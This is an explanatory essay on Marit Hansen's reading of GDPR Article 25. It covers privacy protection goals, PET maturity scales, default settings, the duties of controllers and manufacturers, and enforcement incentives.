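# Marit Hansen on data protection by design and by default under GDPR Article 25

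## What Article 25 requires and how Hansen turns it into design goals

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union law that governs what organisations may do with personal data and what the people concerned can demand of them. It has applied directly in every member state since May 2018. Article 25 concerns the early stage when an organisation is still deciding how its systems will work. Paragraph 1 requires data protection by design, which means building safeguards into systems and procedures. Paragraph 2 requires data protection by default, which means that until somebody changes a setting, the system may use only the personal data its purpose needs. The wording is abstract and contains very few instructions for software developers.

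Marit Hansen, a German computer scientist turned regulator, has spent years working out what those instructions might be. Her research dealt with privacy technology, including digital identity and the vocabulary of anonymity, which is the subject of the interview *The terms of anonymity*. In 2015 she succeeded Thilo Weichert as data protection commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein, Germany's northernmost state. The state premier, Torsten Albig, marked the change with a speech, *Rede von Ministerpräsident Torsten Albig zur Verabschiedung von Dr. Thilo Weichert* (2015). As commissioner, Hansen became head of the state's data protection authority, the ULD, which supervises public bodies and private companies. Five parties jointly nominated her for election in June 2020, in the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Wahl der Landesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz* (2020). The ULD's staffing plan of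 12 March, *Geschäftsverteilungsplan* (2026), still lists her as head of an office of 37 people. On 30 September, n-tv's *Ambrock soll Landes-Datenschutzbeauftragter werden* (2026) reported that Ambrock was to become commissioner soon.

### The two paragraphs and the principles behind them

Article 25(1) is a single, very long sentence, which Hansen (2024) breaks down in her lecture slides *Warmlaufen für Artikel 25 DSGVO* ("Warming up for Article 25 GDPR") by asking who must act, when, under what conditions, what they must do and to what end. The duty falls on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. It applies both when the controller settles on the means of processing and during the processing itself. The controller must take into account the state of the art (how advanced the available techniques are), the cost of implementation, the nature,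 scope, context and purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of the risks to people's rights and freedoms. It must put in place appropriate technical and organisational measures, such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. These measures have to put the data protection principles into effect, build the necessary safeguards into the processing and protect the rights of data subjects, the people whose data the controller processes.

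That sentence names only the controller. In *Data Protection by Design*, slides for a conference in Copenhagen, Hansen (2017) also counted processors, the firms that handle data on a controller's behalf, among the addressees. In *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, slides for a conference in Istanbul, Hansen (2021) listed only controllers, which fits the wording better. The GDPR only encourages manufacturers, in Recital 78 of its preamble.

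Paragraph 2 also binds the controller but omits paragraph 1's list of conditions. Hansen (2016), in *Privacy by Design*, had noted that this list could be limiting, since a controller can cite cost or immature technology. Her 2024 slides describe the conditions for paragraph 2 with one word, "Immer!" (always). The measures must ensure that by default the controller processes only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This applies to the amount of data collected, the extent of the processing, the storage period and the accessibility of the data. The last sentence, which Hansen calls the social network clause, forbids default settings that open personal data to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. The text supports the contrast with paragraph 1, but "always" may be a little strong, because paragraph 2 also refers to "appropriate" measures and controllers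 will try to interpret that word loosely.

Both paragraphs serve the principles in Article 5, which bind every controller anyway. Processing must be lawful, fair and transparent. Purpose limitation ties data to the purposes for which the controller collected them, and data minimisation restricts the data to what those purposes require. The data must be accurate. Storage limitation bars the controller from keeping them in identifiable form for longer than necessary, and integrity and confidentiality require data security. Under the accountability rule in Article 5(2), the controller must also be able to demonstrate compliance. In 2021 Hansen labelled the principles "design requirements". She treated lawfulness as a precondition, met by consent, a contract or another legal ground, and fairness as the theme common to all the principles.

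Article 5 applies regardless of Article 25, which mostly adds requirements about timing and form. The principles have to shape the system before it runs, and a policy document written afterwards is not enough. Hansen noted in 2016 that section 3a of Germany's old Federal Data Protection Act had already contained the idea of data protection by design, and that hardly anyone had enforced it. She described data protection by default as chiefly the old principle of necessity put into practice.

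### Why Hansen reads the article broadly

The German title of Article 25 refers to data protection *durch Technikgestaltung*, through the design of technology. Hansen compares it with the French *dès la conception*, the Spanish *desde el diseño*, the Dutch *door ontwerp* and the Swedish *inbyggt dataskydd* (built-in data protection). Only the German title mentions technology, so she tells her German audiences to understand the duty more broadly than the title suggests. This is a fair inference, because EU law gives all language versions equal authority. She could also have made the point from the German text alone, since paragraph 1 requires organisational as well as technical measures. Her 2024 slides accordingly include many measures that are not software, such as data protection terms in tenders, fixed responsibilities, procedures for handling people's requests, and impact assessments.

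In cryptography's standard example, Alice sends a message to Bob while Eve tries to listen in and Mallory tries to tamper with it. IT security treats Eve and Mallory as the adversaries, but Hansen told her Copenhagen audience that in data protection the adversary is Bob, or at least Bob is one of them. Bob stands for the organisation that receives the data, perhaps legitimately, such as an employer, an insurer or a public office. Hansen treats data processing as an interference with fundamental rights, and she argues that data protection is needed because of the imbalance of power between organisations and individuals. If she is right, security alone cannot fulfil the duty in Article 25. Strong encryption keeps Eve out of a customer database, but it does not stop Bob, who holds the key, from using the data for a new purpose.

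In *Datenschutz und Technik III*, slides for a lecture course in Kiel, Hansen (2025) gives an example of how good engineering can make Bob more dangerous. Database designers want to avoid redundancy because duplicate entries lead to errors. The naive way to eliminate it would be one central database holding everything about everybody in the world. Marketing departments, employers, insurers and criminals would all want access. Attackers would have a single target, and the people in the database would have little influence over who knows what about them. A similar problem arises when designers want to build applications that many users can put to many uses. Identifiers that work across contexts make this easy, but they also let an organisation join up data it collected for separate purposes.

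Paragraph 1 covers both the choice of means and the processing itself, so a controller still has work to do after launch, even if everything was right at that point. Hansen has therefore described the objective since 2016 as designing systems from early on and for the full lifecycle. In the later slides she illustrates this with the plan-do-check-act cycle from quality management, in which an organisation plans a measure, carries it out, checks the result, corrects it and starts again.

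### Six goals to design for

Security engineers already had three goals: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Rost and Bock (2011) proposed six elementary goals for data protection, three of them new. Zwingelberg and Hansen (2012) applied the new goals to electronic identity systems in *Privacy Protection Goals and Their Implications for eID Systems*. The definitions in the table come from Hansen, Jensen and Rost's (2015) workshop slides, *Protection Goals for Privacy Engineering*, which pair each goal with techniques for reaching it.

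| Goal | What must hold | Some of the techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Unauthorised parties cannot access the data or the services that process them | Encryption, access control, splitting data between several holders |
| Integrity | Nobody can change data or services without authority or without detection | Digital signatures, hash values, two-person rules |
| Availability | Access is always possible, in a comprehensible, processable and timely manner | Backups, redundant components |
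| Unlinkability | Nobody can link data across domains that each have their own purpose and context | Collecting less, pseudonyms, separate systems, avoiding identifiers |
| Transparency | People can understand and reconstruct all processing at any time, including its legal and organisational setting | Logs, documentation, notifications, dashboards |
| Intervenability | Intervention is possible in all ongoing or planned processing | Help desks, stop buttons, manual override of automated decisions |

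The lower three goals deal with Bob. Unlinkability limits what he can find out by combining data, transparency lets others see what he is doing, and intervenability lets them stop it. In a footnote to her 2017 slides, Hansen adds that the three classical security goals also apply from the data subject's perspective, whereas a company's security staff would normally start from the company's own assets.

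The German authorities developed the Standard Data Protection Model to turn legal requirements into concrete measures. It takes the six goals, adds data minimisation as a seventh, and divides any processing operation into data, IT systems and processes. Because the goals alone do not determine how much protection a system needs, the controller next grades that need. As Hansen explained the scheme in 2016, ordinary personal data rate as "normal". The grade rises to "high" if the data belong to the specially protected categories, if the consequences for people could be considerable, or if people have no effective means of intervening. It becomes "very high" if people also depend on the processing for their existence and cannot see what happens in it. The controller then compares its existing measures with the model's reference measures and fills the gaps.

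For data, the reference measures for intervenability give people access to their records so that they can have them corrected, blocked or erased. For systems, the measures include an off switch, and for processes, a help desk or single contact point that handles changes and deletions. The measures for unlinkability include pseudonyms, attribute-based credentials (which let people prove one fact about themselves without revealing their identity), separate databases and audits. Developers can work from a list like this more easily than from the text of Article 25 alone.

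The grading is less exact than it may look. Hansen's 2016 slides show the usual risk formula, $R = \sum_{k=1}^{n} I_k \times p(I_k)$, which multiplies the impact of each possible event by its probability and adds up the results. She comments that it only appears to measure risk objectively. Assessing risk from the data subject's side includes estimating the organisation's motive and means to change the purpose of the processing, and nobody has a reliable probability for that. The catalogue was also slow to arrive. The reference measures were still to come in 2017, and in 2021 Hansen was still telling her audience that developers needed help and examples of good solutions.

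### A camera, step by step

Hansen's most concrete example is video surveillance, which she works through in both the 2024 and the 2025 slides. The controller first needs a legal basis for filming, and careful design cannot make filming lawful without one.

The controller next considers how far it can restrict the hours of filming and which areas it can mask or pixelate. A shop worried about burglary may need to film only at night, and only its own door, without the pavement in front of it. The controller then has to decide whether the camera should serve as an "extended eye", with a guard watching a live picture, or whether it should record, and if so how and for how long.

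The last step is buying the camera. Cameras come with free panning, all-round domes, zoom, radio transmission, internet publication and audio recording. Hansen advises buying equipment without the functions the purpose does not require, or at least deactivating them when the camera goes into service. Buying equipment without them is better because Bob can later switch a deactivated microphone back on.

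These choices follow paragraph 2 closely. Restricted hours and masked areas reduce the amount of data collected, the decision about recording determines the storage period, and a camera that cannot publish to the internet limits accessibility. Hansen treats the camera's security separately, under Article 32. Apart from the legal basis, her questions all concern how much the camera captures and what happens to the images, so they relate mainly to minimisation and confidentiality. Applying all six goals to the camera would add at least two more questions: how passers-by can find out who operates it, and how they can have footage erased.

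### When design gets in the way of rights

Pixelation can make erasure requests hard to fulfil. If software blurs every face before storing the recording, the operator may be unable to find a particular visitor's footage. Veale, Binns and Ausloos's 2018 article, *When Data Protection by Design and Data Subject Rights Clash*, argues more generally that design measures can defeat the rights of the people they are supposed to protect. Hansen includes it in the reading list of her 2024 slides. Suppose a company strips the names from its records and files them under random codes. The records still describe individuals, and somebody with enough outside knowledge might recognise a few of them. But when a customer requests a copy of her data, the company says it cannot tell which records are hers, so it can neither provide nor erase them. Article 11 of the GDPR partly excuses the company, since a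 controller need not keep identifying data just to comply with the regulation.

Hansen's own picture of Bob strengthens the objection. The controller picks the measures, and de-identification is a convenient choice when it also ends access requests. In 2016 Hansen warned of a "fig leaf" approach to complying with Article 25, in which controllers take very small steps and document them at length. De-identification chosen for convenience would give a controller similar cover.

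Hansen and colleagues had described the underlying conflict three years before the article appeared. They arrange the six goals as a six-pointed star, in which three axes join opposites: confidentiality and availability, integrity and intervenability, and unlinkability and transparency. They write that the last axis runs from no linkable data and no disclosure of the process to full linkability and full disclosure. The customer's request sits on this axis because the company can answer it only by linking records to her. The objection therefore does not refute the method, but it does count against controllers who pursue only one or two of the goals and call the result data protection by design. Those controllers would also have trouble with the law, since paragraph 1 names the protection of data subjects' rights among its aims.

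The star has no rule for choosing a point on the axis, and the slides describe only the extremes. Erasure also fits the scheme less neatly than access does. The star opposes intervenability to integrity, but here unlinkability blocks the intervention, because a controller cannot delete a record it cannot find. The Standard Data Protection Model helps a little. On its scale, the absence of effective means of intervention is enough to raise the need for protection to "high", so a controller whose design removes those means ought to face stricter demands. The scale still does not determine which goal should take priority.

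In some cases neither has to. Hansen's software measures include separate identifiers for separate purposes, as well as dashboards and portals where people can see their data. A company could combine these by storing a customer's records under a pseudonym that the customer also holds. The customer could then use the pseudonym to view and delete the records, and the company would never have to join them to other data. This works for accounts and apps, but not for the visitor on the blurred recording, who was never given a pseudonym.

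Controllers are more likely to neglect intervenability than unlinkability, and Hansen's 2016 slides explain why. She observed that intervenability hardly features in the privacy engineering literature. It is difficult to formalise and measure, and it has far fewer ready techniques than data minimisation. Often the IT system cannot provide it alone, because it takes a running operation with people responsible for it. A prototype can demonstrate pseudonymisation but not a working help desk. If her observation still holds, a team that has to trade unlinkability against people's rights will find that most of its tools support unlinkability.

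## Which techniques and which default settings the law demands

A controller cannot determine from a catalogue of privacy techniques which ones it must use. Article 25(1) refers to the state of the art, but the GDPR does not define that term. Any shop can buy a camera that masks the pavement, but some cryptographic methods exist only in research papers, and no authority would expect a shop to build one. Most techniques fall between these extremes. Paragraph 2 sets separate requirements for default settings.

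### A scale for maturity

In *Readiness Analysis for the Adoption and Evolution of Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (2015), Hansen, Hoepman and Jensen proposed a way to measure the maturity of privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), which reduce the amount of personal data used or the harm that data can do. They wrote the report for ENISA, the EU's agency for network and information security, while the GDPR was still a draft. They hoped data protection authorities would use it to decide what "state of the art" means in a given context.

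The scale combines readiness with quality. Readiness has six stages, and an assessor can check the evidence for each.

| Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Idea | Somebody has proposed the technique informally, for instance in a blog post |
| Research | At least one peer-reviewed publication focuses on it |
| Proof of concept | At least one working implementation exists |
| Pilot | People outside the laboratory use it, or recently used it, in a real setting |
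| Product | At least one product is on the market, or a business uses the technique in paid work |
| Outdated | The only technology it runs on is obsolete, or it has a devastating flaw that nobody can fix |

Experts may then place the technique higher than this evidence suggests if they give reasons, but they may place it lower only if they dispute the evidence. A technique with an unfixable flaw counts as outdated even if it never got beyond research.

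Readiness alone can mislead, because a poor technique may dominate the market and keep a better one at an earlier stage. Hansen and colleagues therefore have the experts rate quality as well, on a five-step scale from −− (very poor) to ++ (very good). The rating is a weighted average, $\text{quality} = \sum_c w_c \times s_c$, where $s_c$ is the score for each of nine characteristics, from −2 to 2, and $w_c$ is its weight. Protection and trust assumptions (how many people and components users have to trust) each weigh 3/16. Side effects, reliability and performance each weigh 2/16. Ease of integration for developers, ease of maintenance, portability to other platforms and the range of fields the technique suits each weigh 1/16. Hansen and colleagues call the weights "admittedly arbitrary". An expert may depart from the calculated result but has to explain why.

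One example is the IRMACard, a smartcard from a research project that uses attribute-based credentials. Students could print for free at one kiosk by using the card to prove that they belonged to a particular master's programme, without revealing a name, age or identifier. In 2015 Jensen, as assessor, found publications, an implementation and the kiosk, but no commercial product, so the measurable evidence put the card at the pilot stage. To show the arithmetic with invented quality scores, suppose an expert gives the card 2 for protection, 1 each for trust assumptions, reliability, maintainability and transferability, −1 for performance and 0 for everything else. The weighted average is 11/16, or about 0.7, which is closest to +, so the card's maturity would be "pilot+".

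In the real test, the five experts agreed at once on both dimensions. Their agreement is weaker evidence for the method than it appears, because Hansen was one of the five and the assessor was also a co-author of the method. In a less controlled experiment at a summer school, 14 participants rated Tor, the anonymity network, at "product+". Nobody checked their expertise or prevented double submissions, and Hansen and colleagues advise caution about the result.

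One expert in the main test also said the assessment lacked the perspective of the people whose privacy the technique is supposed to protect, including whether they could understand the protection. It was unclear whether a PET's protection should be compared with that of other PETs or with no protection. The scale deliberately leaves out the context of use, so a high score does not show that a technique suits a particular controller. The report warns against simply picking PETs from a list by their scores.

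### What the state of the art can excuse

In *Practical problems in enforcing Data Protection by Design & by Default*, slides for a lecture in Gothenburg, Hansen (2022) set out all thirty combinations of stage and quality and asked which of them Article 25 requires. She cautioned that the scope is the entire processing system, "not one PET component only". A hospital might buy an excellent pseudonymisation tool for its research database and still let every employee search the original records by name. The tool's high score would not show that the hospital complies.

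In *Technischer Datenschutz*, slides for an event in Berlin, Hansen (2017) noted that the state of the art can be an upper limit, so that controllers need not use techniques that are not ready, as well as a lower limit that rules out outdated ones. Her examples of outdated technology in several lectures are MD5, an old method for computing digital fingerprints of files, and the operating system Windows XP, which were both once standard and are now insecure.

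The lower limit can rise quickly. In *Datenschutz „by Design“ & „by Default“*, slides for a conference of data protection officers, Hansen (2019) described the pattern as a recommendation today and a "must" tomorrow, using the example of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In 2015 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security set deadlines for federal agencies to bring existing systems up to a minimum standard, TLS 1.2. The deadlines were July 2015 for communication with citizens, the end of 2016 for data exchanged with businesses and other agencies through specialist systems, and July 2017 for internal traffic. An agency that could not meet its deadline had to notify the Federal Office at least eight weeks beforehand. By 2019 Hansen was already telling her audience to switch to TLS 1.3.

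No comparable body was setting dates for PETs. In 2017 Hansen asked who defines the state of the art and keeps the definition current. The 2015 report had urged the European Commission to have a supranational body maintain a repository of the best available techniques. ENISA (2018) reported that selecting the most appropriate PET was still hard and justifying the choice even harder. Hansen's 2019 slides placed overviews and repositories in the "(near?) future".

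Article 25(1) also lets controllers take cost into account. Hansen answers those who see a loophole here by comparing the article with other provisions. Article 32, on security, contains the same wording about the state of the art and cost, and the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive already had both conditions. Article 24, which makes controllers responsible for complying with the GDPR and for demonstrating that they do, contains neither. Hansen also writes that the two conditions cannot serve as an "excuse" when the risks are high. She points to Article 36, under which a controller must consult the supervisory authority before it starts processing if its own assessment shows a high risk that it has not reduced.

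The comparison supports the conclusion that a controller may have to give up dangerous processing if it cannot afford adequate safeguards. Cost still counts when the risk is lower or when the controller is choosing between two adequate measures. Hansen takes a broad view of cost, which includes effects on infrastructure as well as the purchase price. Many PETs also need several parties to cooperate, which makes a system more complex and the controller more dependent on service providers that it has to supervise.

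Hansen said in 2022 that compliance usually means only being "good enough" considering the risk. A controller may do better and advance the state of the art, but she does not present this as a duty.

### Whether mature techniques should be compulsory

Rubinstein and Good (2020), in *The trouble with Article 25 (and how to fix it)*, propose requiring controllers to use mature "hard" privacy-enhancing technologies for data minimisation. They warn that Article 25 will otherwise be "little more than an afterthought" to ordinary compliance.

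*The trouble with Article 25 and how to fix it*, a longer abstract of the argument, distinguishes hard privacy from soft privacy. Hard privacy avoids trusting anybody else with the data as far as possible, and relies on cryptographic protocols so that the controller receives very little. Soft privacy accepts that people will lose control of their data and must place some trust in the controller. Its tools, such as cookie managers and privacy dashboards, help people make good decisions about sharing. Article 25 does not specify which kind it requires. The abstract criticises its vague language and calls pseudonymisation, the only technique the article names, a poor example.

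Hansen shares much of this diagnosis. In 2017 she observed that the GDPR's model of trust gives controllers little reason to minimise data further once they have demonstrated compliance. She also noted that lawmakers usually specify data protection by restricting which data a controller may collect, which hinders techniques that could prove a fact without disclosing any personal data. Her lists of measures include hard techniques such as attribute-based credentials and multiparty computation (in which several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data). They also include dashboards and access portals.

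Rubinstein and Good disagree with Hansen about what triggers the duty. They would make a hard PET compulsory for data minimisation once it is mature. Hansen calls maturity essential in her 2024 slides, but she also wants controllers to consider effectiveness and side effects, and she measures the whole system against the risk. If credentials that prove only "over 18" are mature, an online wine shop that has to check its customers' age would have to accept them under Rubinstein and Good's rule. Hansen would also ask what infrastructure is available, since she says of proofs of entitlement in general that the data a controller needs depend on how others have designed the infrastructure. If nobody issues such credentials to the shop's customers, the shop cannot accept them.

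Hansen's view is the stronger account of the present law, since Article 25(1) lists the state of the art alongside cost, context and risk. Rubinstein and Good are proposing a change of practice, and they recommend "carrots rather than sticks" in enforcement. Their proposal does address a weakness in Hansen's view. She acknowledges that controllers usually look for standard market solutions, and she expects the market to respond to demand. But a controller whose measures only need to be good enough has little reason to demand a hard PET, and without demand the technique may never become a product. The Lisbon Council's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (2026), a think-tank paper, still finds a gap between the ambition of bringing PETs into the mainstream and the reality. It attributes the gap to fragmented and overly cautious implementation of the law, which is a different explanation from weak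 demand.

Neither approach lets the controller leave data protection to its users. Hansen insisted in 2024 that a controller may not assume people will install protective tools themselves. She also warned against turning away people who do, and cited a 2012 news report that the EU had stopped blocking Tor's anonymisation servers.

### Three kinds of setting

For defaults, Hansen uses a decision tree that goes back to her 2013 paper *Data Protection by Default in Identity-Related Applications* and was still in her lecture slides in 2025. If the user cannot configure a function, its behaviour is built in. If the user can configure it and somebody has set it in advance, it has a default that the user can change. If nobody has set it, the user may or must choose.

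Hansen gives the choice of payment system as an example of a function without a preset. Her other examples are encrypted communication and anonymous use without tracking, either of which a designer could build in or set as a default. A messaging service might encrypt every message and give users no way to turn encryption off. A browser might block tracking by default but let the user allow it for a particular site.

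By 2019 Hansen had added questions to each branch. For all three, she asks who made the decision. For built-in and preset functions, she also asks which setting that person chose. Wherever the user has a say, she asks when and how the user can exercise it. Who decided matters because someone other than the user has always shaped the options. For example, the supplier of a shop's software may have selected the payment systems before the customer, or even the shopkeeper, saw them.

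The tree sorts settings but does not determine what each default should be. In *Data Protection by Default*, slides for a workshop in Vienna, Hansen (2017) distinguishes functions that the service needs for its purpose from extras. The default for any extra purpose, recipient or use of personal data is "no". Defaults for necessary functions are harder to choose. The location of cloud storage, for example, may affect which country's law applies, who else is involved and what the service costs. Hansen advises checking what users expect and where they need to decide for themselves.

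The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, issued Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25. Hansen quotes their definition of "by default", which covers decisions about configuration values or processing options that a system has set or prescribed. In Vienna, she described a default more narrowly in one respect, as an initial setting that people can change but usually need not. A prescribed option need not be changeable, so the Board's wording also fits the built-in branch of her tree. The broader reading is safer, because if paragraph 2 covered only changeable settings, a controller could escape it by removing the switch and then cite the cost of implementation under paragraph 1.

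### Why cost is no excuse for a bad default

Hansen argues that paragraph 2 applies "always" because it leaves out paragraph 1's conditions, including cost. In Vienna she asked whether the omission made the rule more powerful, and concluded that data protection by default is "a rather absolute requirement". In Rome two years later, she wrote "No excuse!" beside the paragraph.

The German text of Article 25 originally said that by default controllers should *grundsätzlich* process only necessary data. Hansen translates this word as "as a rule", which suggests exceptions, and the English text has no equivalent. She called the word a mistake in 2017, and her 2019 slides mark it as a corrected translation error. The correction supports her reading, because German controllers can no longer cite the word to justify an exception.

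She also holds that paragraph 2 goes beyond the necessity principle, under which a controller may process only the data it needs. According to the 2019 conference slides, the paragraph requires both a minimal list of data and a general reduction of risk. She had earlier said in Vienna that the rule influences access rights, encryption and the place of storage. Two clinics might hold identical, minimal patient files but create different risks because one opens them to all staff and the other only to those treating the patient.

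The text of paragraph 2 partly supports this, since it covers more than the amount of data collected, but it ties every part of the duty to what is necessary for each specific purpose. The paragraph therefore goes beyond a necessity principle limited to which data a controller collects. It is doubtful whether it goes beyond necessity as such, and a controller that defines its purpose broadly enough can still justify a great deal of processing.

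### How defaults can go wrong

Hansen listed several ways a company can follow the rule while defeating its aim. It can ship strict defaults that are inconvenient to use, or interrupt users with so many questions that they give up. It can drop the simple version of a service and offer only a personalised one that needs the data. It can also set a good default, but make users who change it consent to massive data collection. Her slides add that in all these cases the company blames data protection law and the authorities.

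Other side effects can occur even when providers act in good faith. If people no longer give up their data by default in exchange for services, business models change and prices may rise. A smart meter might by default transmit one reading a year instead of readings at short intervals, which protects the household but does not help the energy transition. The right default here depends on the purpose, since one reading is enough for an annual bill but a tariff that changes with the time of day needs more. A strict privacy setting can also draw attention away from other defaults, such as those that lock customers in to one provider.

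A single default for everybody may be wrong as well. Hansen's tree contrasts "one size fits all" with defaults for particular groups, such as children. *Funktioniert Datenschutz im Unsichtbaren?* (2017), a summary of one of her talks published in the journal FIfF-Kommunikation, calls one size fits all unrealistic in many areas, but adds that detailed settings require too much time and skill from most people. It considers consent to organ donation and living wills as possible models, presumably because people make those decisions once and in advance.

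Group defaults create a problem because a service that treats children differently has to find out who is a child. Hansen's list of tricks includes collecting more data to find the best default for each user, and an age check could easily become an example. A service can avoid this by giving everybody the children's settings at first. Adults who want less restrictive settings could then unlock them with a credential that proves their age without revealing their birth date or anything else.

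### Deceptive and addictive design

A default protects people only until they change it. The summary of Hansen's talk describes the default as often just a starting point, and a company that profits from data has an interest in getting people to change it. In 2022 Hansen said that designers rarely start from data protection. She also listed "dark patterns", interfaces that steer people into choices against their interests, and "addictive design", which keeps them using a service. Her example of a dark pattern was Facebook's configuration of face biometrics, taken from the Norwegian Consumer Council's report *Deceived by Design* (2018). Her slides of 2024 and 2025 state that Article 25(2) is also relevant to both practices, but give no reasons.

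The connection to deceptive design is fairly clear. The social network clause requires the individual's intervention before data become public. If clicking a misleading button counted as intervention, a company could keep a perfectly protective default and still trick people into making their data public. A regulator could answer that a click obtained by deception is not a real intervention, and could also rely on the fairness principle in Article 5, which applies however "default" is interpreted.

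Paragraph 2 has a weaker connection to addictive design. More time on a service usually produces more data, and a feed that adjusts to every pause may process far more than is needed to display posts. In that case paragraph 2 applies to the tracking. But an endless feed in date order can also keep people scrolling for hours, and the company would comply with paragraph 2 as long as it processed only the data necessary to show the posts.

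## Who is responsible: controllers, manufacturers and regulators

A social network usually designs its own feed, so Article 25 applies to the company that made the design choices. Most controllers, such as a dental practice that buys patient software or a school that subscribes to a learning platform, did not write the code they use but are still responsible for it under Article 25. Recital 78 only encourages manufacturers to consider data protection, and a recital cannot create a duty.

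In the ULD's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2026*, her annual report on 2025, Hansen calls this the GDPR's *Herstellerlücke* (manufacturer gap). She partly blames it for controllers' poor use of the two years they had to prepare for the GDPR. With support from manufacturers and more standardisation, she writes, controllers would not have felt they each had to reinvent the wheel.

### Why the controller cannot pass the duty on

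Risk managers usually distinguish four ways to treat a risk: avoid it, reduce it, transfer it or accept it. Hansen presented this list in 2024 and warned that the controller "is and remains responsible", so the legal duty cannot be transferred. An insurer may pay for the consequences of a leak and a contractor may run the servers, but the controller still has to comply. In her 2026 report she applies the same rule to data protection officers, who advise and check but do not relieve management of its responsibility. Her objection to relying on users' own protective tools is also consistent with this rule.

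Authorities have held controllers responsible for their suppliers' work. *Unlocking Data Protection By Design & By Default* (Michelakaki and Barros Vale, 2023), a study for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes how a contractor for the Polish energy provider Fortum failed to secure a system properly, and outsiders copied the data of 137,314 customers. The Polish authority found that Fortum had breached Article 25(1) by failing to audit the contractor. Italy's authority fined the city of Rome €800,000, partly because the city had not told the companies running its parking meters how and for how long to process drivers' data.

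These decisions make sense if the controller can influence its supplier. In a Belgian case from the same study, it could not. The federal finance ministry had put tax documents online with a Microsoft login, which according to the ministry was optional at first. Microsoft then made it compulsory. The Belgian authority treated the ministry as the controller because it had chosen Microsoft's service, but did not find that it had breached Article 25, because Microsoft had made the change unilaterally. Holding the ministry responsible did not help citizens, who needed a Microsoft account to read public tax guidance.

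### How pressure is supposed to reach manufacturers

In *Datenschutz aus Europa*, her slides for a lecture in Kiel, Hansen (2018) described Article 25 as indirectly addressing service providers and manufacturers, and as important for every procurement. A controller that has to prove compliance needs products that make compliance possible. If enough controllers demand such products, manufacturers that cannot supply them lose business. Four years later, her wish list in Gothenburg still included both the demand from controllers and the effects on manufacturers.

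Public authorities could create much of this demand because they buy so much software. The European Parliament wanted to make data protection by design a prerequisite for public tenders, but the final Recital 78 says only that tenders should take it into consideration. Hansen also lists data protection as a possible condition for public funding. Governments can also replace their suppliers. In her 2026 report, Hansen praises Schleswig-Holstein's move to open-source software and expects other administrations to find the same change easier once somebody has shown how to do it.

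Certification is of limited use. Article 25(3) lets a controller use an approved certificate as one element in demonstrating compliance, but the GDPR provides certificates only for processing operations, so a camera maker cannot obtain one for its camera. Hansen writes that even certificates for processing remain the exception, and that industry associations have used codes of conduct only in "homeopathic" amounts. She would like these codes to include design requirements for each industry, so that its members could standardise their processing, privacy notices and handling of people's requests.

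Technical standards are better suited to manufacturers, who can build to them without being controllers. Hansen's 2024 slides list the European standard EN 17529, on data protection by design and by default, and a 2023 technical report for the video surveillance industry. But manufacturers can ignore a voluntary standard if they see no demand for it.

### Why the pressure may be too weak

Lee Bygrave, a law professor in Oslo, predicted many of these difficulties in *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2017), before the GDPR applied. He argues that the language of Article 25 is so vague and complex that engineers without legal training will struggle to decipher it. The vagueness also makes stiff penalties hard to justify, so the law needs other incentives, and it offers few. Those it does offer include requiring authorities to consider a controller's measures when setting a fine, and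 sometimes exempting controllers with good safeguards from notifying people of a breach.

Bygrave's objection about timing is more damaging to Hansen's position. Article 25(1) starts to apply when a controller decides on the means of processing, and by then a manufacturer may have finished the product years earlier. Some of the most important design decisions come from bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes basic internet standards and is hardly a controller. Bygrave also doubts that demand will lead manufacturers to build in privacy protection. There was no thriving market for privacy technology, controllers might lack the power to create one, and many businesses and governments depend on practices that strong privacy protection would obstruct. A dental practice, for example, can ask for better software, but it will probably have to choose from what the market offers.

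Winau, Kaiser and colleagues (2021), in *Datenschutz durch Technikgestaltung und unternehmerische Strategie in der Digitalwirtschaft*, examined the incentives with a game-theoretic model of a firm and a data protection authority. The firm chooses $x$, the extent of its unlawful data use, where 0 means full compliance. Its profit is

$$\Pi_F = g_0 + (a - qP)\,x - \frac{c_F(1-x)^2}{2}$$

Here $g_0$ is the firm's ordinary profit, $a$ is its gain from unlawful use, $q$ is the probability of an inspection, $P$ is the fine plus expected damages, and $c_F$ is the cost of protective technology. The authority chooses $q$. It gains $V$ from uncovering a breach and pays inspection costs of $c_S q^2/2$, which grow faster than the number of inspections. If both sides respond optimally to each other, the result is

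$$x^* = \frac{(a+c_F)\,c_S}{c_F c_S + VP}$$

If, to use invented numbers, $P$ is 4 and everything else is 1, then $x^*$ is 0.4. Doubling the penalty lowers $x^*$ to about 0.22, but doubling the authority's inspection costs instead raises it to about 0.67. High maximum fines therefore achieve little if the authority cannot afford to inspect. Unlawful use never falls to zero in this model, because an authority that expected no breaches would have no reason to look for them.

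In a second version, the authority cannot tell firms that gain little from misusing data from those that gain a lot. It inspects all of them at the same moderate rate, which is too often for the first group and too rarely for the second. A certificate could solve this if compliant firms found it easier to obtain. But the more valuable the certificate becomes, the more reason the other firms have to pass the test once and then return to their old practices. Winau and colleagues therefore recommend strict checks and regular renewal. They add, citing Hansen's legal commentary, that a certificate does not protect a controller from inspection.

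The model does not include manufacturers as players, and they benefit only if firms start buying better products. It also assumes that a firm pays damages only after a successful inspection, although people can sue without waiting for the authority. The model is most useful for showing why weak supervision undermines Hansen's indirect route, since a controller that does not expect an inspection has less reason to press its supplier.

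### Binding manufacturers directly

The ULD belongs to the DSK, the joint conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities. In *DSGVO-Reform* (2025), a resolution of 12 December, the DSK asked for the GDPR itself to impose duties on manufacturers and providers of standard hardware and software. The proposal was essentially unchanged from 2019, when the DSK first made it, but it now had political support, since the German chancellor and the state premiers had adopted a similar aim eight days earlier. Hansen titled a chapter of her 2026 report "Game changer manufacturer responsibility – perhaps already in sight".

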